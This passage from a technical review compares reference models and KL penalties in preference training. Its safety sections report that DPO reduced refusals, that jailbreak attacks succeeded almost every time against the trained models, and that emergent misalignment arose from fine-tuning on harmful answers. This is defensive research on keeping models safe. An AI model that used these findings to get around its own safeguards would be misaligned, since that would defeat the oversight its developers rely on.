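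No update schedule worked well everywhere. On the dialogue data, the 2.8B model did best with one or two copies per run, and with 19 copies (τ = 64), DPO won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0%. Llama 3, however, did best with 14 copies. KTO beat its fixed-reference version at τ = 512 but lost 79% of comparisons at τ = 1,024, which allows a single copy late in the run. Training and generation both became unstable at α = 0.9 and at τ below 16.

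### Quality at the same distance

Comparing models that have moved equally far from the SFT model is a better test of whether updates reduce overoptimization. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8B model on the dialogue data at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

When the policy stayed close to the SFT model, fixed and updated references gave similar scores. At larger KL divergences, quality declined with a fixed reference but kept rising for longer with an updated one and reached a higher peak. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not achieve the same quality. In theory, if each round is optimized exactly, resetting the reference between rounds gives the same optimum as a single round with a smaller β, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

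The probabilities of the labelled responses are consistent with this. DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The TR-DPO model gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data. It also wrote better answers, so Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that preventing this shift matters more than making rejected responses improbable.

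This is the best evidence for TR-DPO, because the comparison includes distance and doesn't rely on borrowed scores. However, it comes from only one small model and one automated judge. Updating the reference also did not remove the risk of overoptimization, since the model trained with soft updates at β = 0.01 began to repeat words.

In the small decision task with 27 sequences, updating the reference stopped probability from leaking to unseen sequences under IPO, as it had under DPO. Under KTO, probability did not leak even with a fixed reference, so the task does not explain why updating helped KTO on real data.

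### When the reference itself degrades

An updated reference can restrain the policy only while the reference remains a good model. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that this does not always hold in image generation. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Diffusion-DPO adapts the DPO loss to diffusion models like this one.

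Copying the trained model into the reference every 32 steps left the trained model unable to produce plausible images. The paper suggests that each copy moves the reference further from the original model. Once the reference generates poor images, staying close to it no longer keeps the trained model's images plausible, and the next copy is worse still. The paper does not prove this explanation, but copying less often did less damage, and so did limiting how far the reference could move.

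Their remedy limits how far the reference, but not the trained model, can move from the original model. They estimate the reference's distance from the original by comparing the two models' denoising losses on a small sample of preferred images. When the estimate passes a threshold, they stop updating the reference. With this limit, updating the reference beat using a fixed one at all three update intervals tested (32, 64 and 128 steps).

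Kang and colleagues also tried other ways to let the model move further from the original. The table shows how often each version's images scored higher than the original model's, averaged over five scoring models.

| Change to Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4 |
| Learning rate raised fivefold | 24.4 |
| β reduced from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5 |
| Reference returns to the original at the threshold | 69.6 |
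| Reference freezes at the threshold | 76.8 |
| The same, with changes to how training weights the denoising steps | 78.8 |

As with TR-DPO on Pythia, a smaller β did not reproduce the benefit of a moving reference. But supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone, a simpler method with no reference, also reached 76.8%. Updating the reference therefore brought Diffusion-DPO level with fine-tuning, and only the full method scored higher. With two other preference losses, the full method added about one point or less on the same prompts.

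Language models may tolerate more frequent updates, since Llama 3 improved when the current model was copied into the reference every 16 or 32 steps. Training was unstable with intervals shorter than 16 steps, which suggests that language models also have a limit, but nobody has tested whether freezing the reference at a threshold would raise that limit.

### New references and fresh data

TR-DPO and the image experiments reused the same labelled pairs throughout. In iterated training, each round starts from the previous round's model, uses that model as the reference, and usually trains on new pairs. An improvement could then come from the new reference, the new pairs, or both.

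Stepwise DPO (sDPO) changes the reference between rounds without generating new data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, split existing preference data into two parts and trained SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, on one after the other. They started with the easier part, judging ease by how often the initial model already favoured the preferred response. The table shows the average over four multiple-choice benchmarks, followed by TruthfulQA, the one that changed most.

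| Training | Average of four | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| DPO on all the data | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| sDPO, easier data first | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.6 | 67.8 |

With a random split, the new reference gave no improvement over plain DPO. The gain appeared only when the easier data came first, and more than two thirds of it came from TruthfulQA. Kim and colleagues did not train on the ordered data with a fixed reference, so the ordering alone might have been enough to produce the gain. However, they changed the reference only once, and Llama 3 also gained little from a single copy.

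Ackermann and colleagues' online summarization runs are the clearest comparison with fresh data on both sides. Resetting the reference beat keeping it fixed even though both policies kept training on new summaries, so fresh data can't explain the difference.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) proposes M-DPO for models that alternate between writing and reading a tool's output. M-DPO's implicit reward adds up the log ratios of policy to reference for the model's own turns and leaves out the tool's messages. Ordinary DPO scores those messages as if the model had written them, so its margins also depend on how well the policy and the reference predict the tool's output. The M-DPO derivation is exact only when the model's text fully determines what the tool returns.

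Alami and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for three rounds of SPIN, a self-play method, using their mixture of the previous and original models as the reference. When the rejected answers came from the two most recent models, the average over six benchmarks rose from 46.65 to 47.60. When they came only from the latest model, the average rose from 46.63 to 46.69. Both runs used the same rule for the reference, so the source of the rejected answers seems to have mattered, although a difference of about one point between single runs is weak evidence.

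The benefit of tying the policy to the original model is harder to judge. When the original's weight in the mixture exceeded 0.2, the policy stayed too close to it and scores hardly rose between rounds. Alami and colleagues therefore report results only for a weight of 0.05. Under a fixed reward, three exact rounds at that weight would multiply the reward in the exponent by 2.85/β, only 5% less than the 3/β under full resets. The regularized model appeared to beat plain SPIN on humanities and science questions in MT-Bench, but that benchmark has only about ten questions per category.

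### Merging past models

Resetting the reference to the latest model can carry label errors into the next round. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with three rounds of DPO. After each round, the current policy wrote new answers and a reward model ranked them. Fu and Xue then reversed some of the labels at random.

The method replaces the latest model with a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far. It chooses the averaging coefficients by how well the merged model separates preferred from rejected responses, and an entropy bonus discourages it from relying on a single model. The merged model serves as the next reference. The table gives percentage win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

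| Reference after round 1 | Labels reversed | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 10% | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Simple average | 10% | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned average | 10% | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Latest model | None | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Learned average | None | 66.1 | 70.8 |

With the latest model as the reference, quality kept rising when no labels were changed, but peaked in the second round when 10% of them were wrong. The 1.8-point drop after that peak could be chance, since the test had only 1,000 prompts. The win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is less likely to be chance.

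Fu and Xue attribute the advantage of merging mainly to label errors accumulating less. Their results suggest a broader cause, because the learned average still led by 6.9 points in the third round without reversed labels, compared with 8.7 points when 10% were reversed. A reference that retains part of the earlier models may limit overoptimization whether or not the labels are wrong. rDPO, a DPO variant that corrects the loss for label noise, was also effective, scoring 65.9% with 10% of labels reversed, ahead of the simple average.

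The reference changed after the first round in all of these runs. They show that the choice of new reference matters when every method collects data in the same way, but they don't show whether using the original SFT model as the reference would have worked better or worse.

### Choosing a different reference from the start

A developer can also pick a better reference in advance and keep it fixed. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference helped only in some pairings of models, and Kim and colleagues saw something similar. They compared three references for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral-based models by average benchmark score.

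| Reference | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| A stronger 70B model | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| A 7B model already trained with DPO | 70.1 | 69.7 |

The small DPO-trained model was the best reference in both cases, so previous preference training seems to have mattered more than size. Kim and colleagues warn that developers often don't know what data an open model was trained on, and that data may include the same preference pairs.

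*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trains on the same preference pairs twice. It first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and keeps the result as a reference. It then trains the original SFT model with DPO against that reference.

The first run changes how much weight each pair gets in the second. Suppose β = 0.1 and the SFT model has a margin of −20 on two pairs. The first run raises one margin to −5 and lowers the other to −25. In ordinary DPO, both pairs start with a weight of one half. In the second run of Pre-DPO, the first pair starts at σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the second at σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The second run therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model learned in the first run. That may filter out some wrong labels, but it also reduces the weight of correct labels that are hard to learn.

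On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Pre-DPO improved on the first run by an average of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard. Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and β for each method, which makes a poorly tuned baseline less likely. Pre-DPO requires a second training run. When Liu and colleagues earlier tried essentially the same procedure on Mistral 7B, the new model scored only 0.5 points higher than its reference, so the benefit isn't consistent.

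Pan and colleagues also argue that TR-DPO's frequent updates weaken the reference's restraint and push the pairs towards equal weights, which discards the information that Pre-DPO is meant to use. TR-DPO's strong results on Llama 3 suggest that weighting pairs equally is not necessarily harmful. In theory, Pre-DPO has the same optimum as a second round after a reset, because the optimum depends on the reference, not the starting weights. Any advantage of returning to the SFT model must therefore come from the short training runs used in practice.

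Kim and colleagues had considered starting every round from the SFT model in this way but rejected it because the initial loss was much higher. A higher initial loss is a poor reason to expect worse answers. In the example, the pair with a weight of 0.82 starts with a loss of 1.70 instead of 0.69 only because the reference already has a larger log-probability margin for the preferred answer than the policy does.

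Their measurements suggest a more serious risk, that the reference may no longer distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the average reference margin was −38.6 for the SFT model and +84.4 for a model already trained on those pairs. If β = 0.1, a pair with these margins would start the second run with a weight above 0.9999. When most pairs have weights that close to 1, easy and hard pairs count almost equally. Pre-DPO therefore needs a first run that stops before the model fits the pairs this closely, or a smaller β in the second run.

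### References that have lost rare behaviours

Developers often distil a large model into a small one, training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs, before preference training. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for doing preference training first. A distilled model tends to keep common behaviours and lose rare ones. If it then serves as the reference, the KL penalty discourages the policy from recovering a rare behaviour that people want, and the policy seldom produces examples of it to learn from.

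The first experiment compared preference training before and after distillation on points in a plane, where the true distribution had eight clusters and one of them was the target. The broad model had six clusters and the distilled model had three or four. Over 20 runs with PPO and with online DPO, preference training before distillation gave higher rewards and more consistent results. Longer training did not make up for distilling first.

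They then used SmolLM2 language models, with a 360-million-parameter model as the broad reference and a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. Again, preference training the larger model before distilling it gave higher rewards than the reverse order. After DPO, however, the model distilled before preference training covered slightly more of the original distribution. This experiment also doesn't test rare behaviours directly, because the target model that defined the reward concentrated on outputs that were already common.

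Cha and Cho attribute the failure in DPO to a gradient that vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. At the start of training, however, every pair has a weight of one half, so the gradient does not vanish. The effect is the premature satisfaction described earlier, which slows training later on but doesn't prevent it from starting.

In both experiments, the distilled model was the starting policy as well as the reference. Without the reference, the policy would no longer be penalised for recovering a rare behaviour, but it would still seldom produce that behaviour, so online training would have few examples of it to reward.

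## Safety tests: refusals, harmful answers and drift

A model can win more comparisons on general instructions while refusing fewer dangerous requests, so win rates can't show whether training with a reference model keeps a model safe. Safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, gives harmful answers, or complies with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its safeguards.

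### How displacement can reverse a meaning

Likelihood displacement is harmless if the probability lost by the preferred response goes to an equally good one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it catastrophic when the probability goes to a much worse response. They found catastrophic displacement even when the model only had to give a one-word answer to whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model on the preferred words with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words.

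Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely. Pairs with opposite meanings did less harm. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes". IPO gave similar results.

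The cause lies in how a model chooses its next token. The model compares its hidden embedding, an internal state, with a vector for each token and gives more probability to tokens whose vectors match it better. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels their shared meaning, and what remains can point towards the opposite meaning.

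Suppose each vector has two coordinates, agreement and informality, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the state raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the vector for "No" to raise its score, so displacement occurs only when the change in the state has the stronger effect.

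For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the first term is an inner product. The score resembles the condition under which Chen and colleagues showed that a preferred response loses probability, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, Razin and colleagues trained models on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording differs, did not predict the loss.

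### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues then took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as preferable to other answers, and a reward model chose when both answers were refusals or neither was.

DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

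For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, as with "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs with no refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the data.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals declined again. Adding a supervised term to DPO also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Most of the discarded pairs contained two answers of the same kind, so a simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer might give much of the same benefit.

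### What the reference failed to do

The reference was a frozen copy of a model that refused 74.4% of the prompts. That model had also written the training responses, so the experiment met DPO's original assumption about the source of the data. The reference still didn't preserve the refusals, because the DPO loss doesn't change if both refusals in a pair lose the same share of their probability, even when that probability goes to a harmful answer.

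A KL penalty on the policy's own answers would have penalized the change only weakly. Refusals can fall from 74.4% to 33.4% with an average KL divergence of as little as 0.37 nats, which is a penalty of 0.037 at β = 0.1. Online training would have corrected the change more strongly, because the policy's harmful answers would have received low rewards.

Removing the reference wouldn't have solved the problem either. The analysis by Razin and colleagues covers any loss that depends only on the policy's margin, including DPO without its reference. From the equations of Chen and colleagues, the preferred response keeps its probability if the coefficient that raises it, d_w, is large enough relative to the one that lowers the rejected response, d_l:

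d_w / d_l ≥ ρ × (length of the rejected response's gradient) / (length of the preferred response's gradient)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If ρ is 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long, the ratio has to be at least 1.2. In DPO it is always 1, while the supervised terms in CPO and ORPO raise it.

In SimPO, the ratio is the rejected response's length in tokens divided by the preferred response's length. SimPO might therefore protect a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer, but offer less protection when the rejected answer is shorter. This prediction comes from the equations, because the refusal experiment used DPO. Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which adjusts the ratio during training and can be added to existing losses.

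### The same safety data with and without a reference

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with several losses on the same safety data. GPT-4o wrote one safe and one unsafe answer to each query in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge found unsafe or unintelligible.

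| Training | Qwen 3 8B, MultiJail | Qwen 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| SFT on the safe answers | 17.1 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 18.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| KTO | 18.7 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| ORPO | 19.1 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| SimPO | 19.3 | 18.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Using a reference model made almost no difference on Qwen. On Llama, DPO and KTO, which use one, produced fewer failures than ORPO and SimPO. Nearly all of DPO's lead on MultiJail came from Swahili, where 53% of its answers failed, compared with 77% for both ORPO and SimPO. In the other nine languages, the average failure rate was 3.5% for DPO and 3.7% for both ORPO and SimPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Korean and Swahili together accounted for most of the gap.

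The training data included neither language, so the reference may have helped safety carry over to languages outside that data. ORPO and SimPO made Llama less safe in Swahili than it had been before training. DPO also preserved more of Llama's general knowledge. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 41.5% after DPO, and to about 35% after ORPO or SimPO. But it fell to 33.8% after KTO, which also uses a reference, so having a reference was not enough to prevent that loss.

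This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. ORPO and SimPO change other parts of the loss too, and Qin and colleagues used all of these methods as baselines for their own method. On chat benchmarks, changing β was enough to change which method scored higher. A cleaner test would remove only the reference from DPO and tune each version separately. Liu and colleagues did this for general instructions, but none of the safety experiments described here did.

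How a developer prepares the pairs can matter more than these differences between losses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) used DPO to train models on pairs in which the safer response was preferred. With the reference model kept in place, cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one raised the share of safe answers to 500 harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral 7B, and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama 3 8B. According to the paper, this works because refusals and harmful answers usually differ from the start, so truncation concentrates training on the part that matters most.

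### Safety with a moving reference

TR-DPO seems to improve harmlessness as well as general quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 score Pythia 2.8B's answers to provocative prompts. TR-DPO was significantly more likely than DPO to score higher on harmlessness when it used soft updates with α = 0.5 or 0.6, or hard updates every 512 or 1,024 steps. Coherence, correctness and helpfulness also improved, so part of the gain in harmlessness may come from better answers overall.

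The benefit did not extend to jailbreaks. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two automated attacks on models trained with DPO, IPO and KTO, with and without updates.

| Training | First attack, best prompt (% successful) | First attack, best five prompts (% successful) | Second attack (% successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 98 | 98 | 100 |
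| KTO | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| TR-KTO, soft updates | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| TR-KTO, hard updates | 94 | 99 | 100 |

IPO's results were just as poor. The attacks succeeded so close to 100% of the time that any small change in safety from updating the reference would be hard to detect. The results also omit the starting models, so they can't show whether preference training itself weakened any safeguards. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that jailbreak resistance is a separate problem from overoptimization and needs its own methods.

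A moving reference clearly did damage in another experiment by Qin and colleagues. Their method, self-distillation, uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English, which activates its stronger English safeguards. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two copies' predictions. The teacher's weights normally stay frozen, but Qin and colleagues also tried moving them a fraction α of the way towards the student's at each update.

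| α | Failures on MultiJail (%) | Failures on PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 10.0 | 7.6 | 66.8 |
| 0.01 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 0.02 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 58.5 |

At α = 0.05, the model was no safer on PKU-SafeRLHF than before training and much less safe on MultiJail. TR-DPO, however, worked well on Llama 3 with a far faster update (α = 0.8). A likely reason for the difference is that TR-DPO still learns from fixed preference labels. Here the teacher is the only source of information about safe behaviour, so nothing in the training corrects mistakes it picks up from the student.

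### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

The best evidence that keeping a model close to a safe one can limit broader harm comes from supervised fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this.

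Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was fine-tuned on four sets of subtly harmful answers, each with 5,400 training examples. The loss was the usual supervised loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence between the model being trained and the original, measured on the training examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the same field as the training data.

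| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the general misalignment in every case. The models also gave fewer incoherent answers, so an increase in nonsense doesn't explain the drop. These figures come from single runs, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

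The last two columns show that the penalty also reduced what the model learned from its training data. This is useful when the data is harmful, but it can also happen with harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems whose operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30% and 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, about the same as before training.

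The penalty lowered scores less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 87.7% with a KL penalty and to 90.7% without one. The penalty seems to lower performance most when a task requires the model to contradict something it has learned firmly.

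Adding safe examples to the training data avoided most of these drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues chose harmless question-and-answer pairs that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data reduced general misalignment to an average of 1.0%, compared with 1.6% for the KL penalty. The model still learned the swapped operators and the narrow harmful behaviour, although its answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty. A reference is therefore not the only way to preserve safe behaviour during fine-tuning. The penalty's protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and others that broad misalignment emerges after a little training without the penalty.

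### How much carries over to preference training

These results support an explicit KL penalty more than they support DPO's reference. Kaczér and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token throughout the training examples, whereas DPO uses only the margin between two whole responses. The KL penalty in RLHF and the penalties on sampled responses in EXPO and in Song and colleagues' HyPO are closer to what Kaczér and colleagues tested. Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment measured only how much the penalty hindered learning, not whether it prevented harm.

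The threat was also different, because the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers, and keeping the model close to the original worked against learning them. Preference data for safety, by contrast, usually favours the safe answer. In the refusal experiment, the labels were sensible and the harm came from a side effect of the loss.

A whole-response KL penalty can also fail to reflect how much a few tokens matter. Suppose the reference begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and the policy does so with probability 0.1, but they agree on every later token. The KL divergence for the whole response is 1.76 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per token averaged over 200 tokens, even though the policy has gone from usually refusing to usually complying.

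Qin and colleagues, citing Qi and others, argue that a response's safety depends largely on the few tokens that express a refusal. Their self-distillation method therefore gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's predictions differ. On Llama 3 8B, this weighting reduced the failure rate on MultiJail from 3.3% to 2.0% when the student generated the training responses, and from 4.6% to 2.9% when the teacher did. A developer could weight a reference penalty in the same way.

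Another option is to apply the penalty only to prompts where safety is at stake. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes measuring the KL divergence from a safe original model on a separate set of safety examples, while the model learns its new task from other data. That should interfere less with tasks such as the swapped operators, because the penalty doesn't directly oppose new answers to arithmetic questions. A developer can also weaken the penalty as training proceeds, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits while still allowing it to learn the task.

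### Why a reference preserves faults as well as safeguards

Kaczér and colleagues assume that the original model is aligned, but in preference training the reference is often an SFT model with faults that the developer wants to correct. The KL term penalizes those corrections as much as it penalizes damage.

In this example, two prompts each have two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. On the first prompt, the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, but a faulty reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than the refusal. On the second, the reference model gives the harmful answer 90% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores the refusal 1 point higher. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the harmful answer.

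| β | Safe reference, faulty reward | Unsafe reference, correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.04% |

A large β preserves the safe behaviour on the first prompt but also most of the unsafe behaviour on the second. A small β does the reverse, so no single value works well for both prompts. The developer needs more accurate rewards, a safer reference, or different penalties for different prompts.

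Training without a reference model doesn't remove the starting model's faults, because the policy still starts from the same weights. Before training, Llama 3 8B failed on 65% of the Swahili requests in PKU-SafeRLHF. After safety training in other languages, it failed on 68% with DPO, which uses a reference model, and on 73% with ORPO and 72% with SimPO, which don't.

Updating the reference can also preserve faults that appear during training. If a developer used the Llama model that refused only 33.4% of unsafe prompts as the new reference, a KL penalty in the next round would keep the policy near that rate and make it harder to return to 74.4%. Any bound on harm relative to the reference would also be measured from the weakened model. Developers could catch this by checking refusal rates before each update. The loss on preference pairs would not reveal the problem, because it fell while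 the refusals were disappearing.

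## What published training recipes do

Developers who release open models often publish their training recipes. These recipes are observational evidence, so they show which methods worked well enough to release but not how the alternatives would have done. In several well-documented recipes from late 2024 and 2025, the developers kept the reference model when they trained on preference pairs. When they trained on answers that a program can check, many of them removed the KL penalty or updated the reference.

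### Tülu 3's comparison of losses

The most detailed in-house comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the Tülu 3 models in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with four methods. The table gives average scores over a broad set of benchmarks. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ except where noted.

| Method | β | Passes over the data | Batch size | Average score |
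|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| PPO (learning rate 10⁻⁶) | 0.0325 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO (learning rate 10⁻⁶) | 0.05 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
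| Length-normalized DPO (learning rate 10⁻⁷) | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log ratio of policy to reference by the number of tokens in the response. Its loss is the same as SimPO's, except that the reference's length-normalized margin for each pair replaces the constant γ. Comparing the two is therefore close to a direct test of whether the reference margin is worth having.

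The results don't settle whether preference optimization needs a reference model. The version with the reference scored 2.3 points higher than SimPO at β = 10 and 5 points lower at β = 2. It also trained for 12 times as many steps as SimPO, because it made three passes with a smaller batch. Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, but Ai2 tried six settings for it and one for plain DPO. Those six scores span more than 10 points, which is more than the gaps between methods. Cutting three passes to one added 3.9 points, but Ai2 didn't run plain DPO with a single pass.

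Meng and colleagues had tested length normalization in DPO a few months earlier. It helped substantially only on the Mistral base model, where the preference data had a strong length bias. Ai2's better result may therefore depend on its data or on the extra tuning.

Ai2 trained its final 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with length-normalized DPO, using β = 5 and one pass over the data. This method divides by response length, so its β is on a different scale from ordinary DPO's. For a 200-token response, β = 5 is equivalent to 0.025 in ordinary DPO, which is less strict than the usual 0.1. For a 500-token response, it is equivalent to 0.01, the value that worked best for Mistral in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

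Later in development, Ai2 compared PPO with DPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and the DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Ai2 trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work might have improved PPO. The difference in machine time was a large part of Ai2's decision to use DPO.

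Ai2 had little need to drop the reference model to save memory, because it could compute and store the model's log-probabilities before training. Doing so gave training losses nearly identical to those of the standard implementation.

Other choices mattered about as much as the loss. Replacing UltraFeedback with Ai2's own preference data added 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. On the final 70B data, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average from 71.1 to 74.4.

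### DPO in the OLMo models

Ai2 reused this recipe for OLMo 2 in January 2025, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes OLMo's version of DPO as length-normalized, with the initial policy as a fixed reference.

Olmo 3, from December 2025, also uses DPO, but Ai2 used it to improve reasoning, with the pairs of strong and weak Qwen 3 responses described earlier. Most developers of reasoning models had skipped preference training, which they associated with matching human taste, though *Olmo 3* (2025) names SmolLM3 as an exception.

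| Training of a 7B development model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The preferred responses were no longer good enough to imitate, but the contrast with the worse ones was still useful. Reference-free methods such as CPO and ORPO would be risky on data like this, because the supervised term they rely on to keep the policy from drifting would train the model to imitate responses that make it worse.

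A supervised term can help even when training uses a reference. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested this on the 7B Olmo 3 SFT model with a variant of DPO that compares groups of eight responses. At β = 2 without a supervised term, the average over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 38.2% after 200 steps to zero after 1,139. With the term at full weight, the average was 46.5% at the end of training, and also raising β to 10 brought it to 50.4%. The reference evidently did not prevent the collapse at β = 2. A higher β, which holds the model closer to the reference, might have prevented it without the supervised term, but the comparison has no such run.

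The two results are compatible. A supervised term counteracts likelihood displacement, but it also teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses, which makes the model worse if those responses are poor. Which effect is larger depends on the data and on how weakly the rest of the loss constrains the policy.

Ai2 made only one pass over the Olmo 3 preference pairs and tuned the size of the dataset, because it found early stopping important. It therefore relied on short training to limit drift, even though it also used a reference model.

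### DAPO and the removal of the KL penalty

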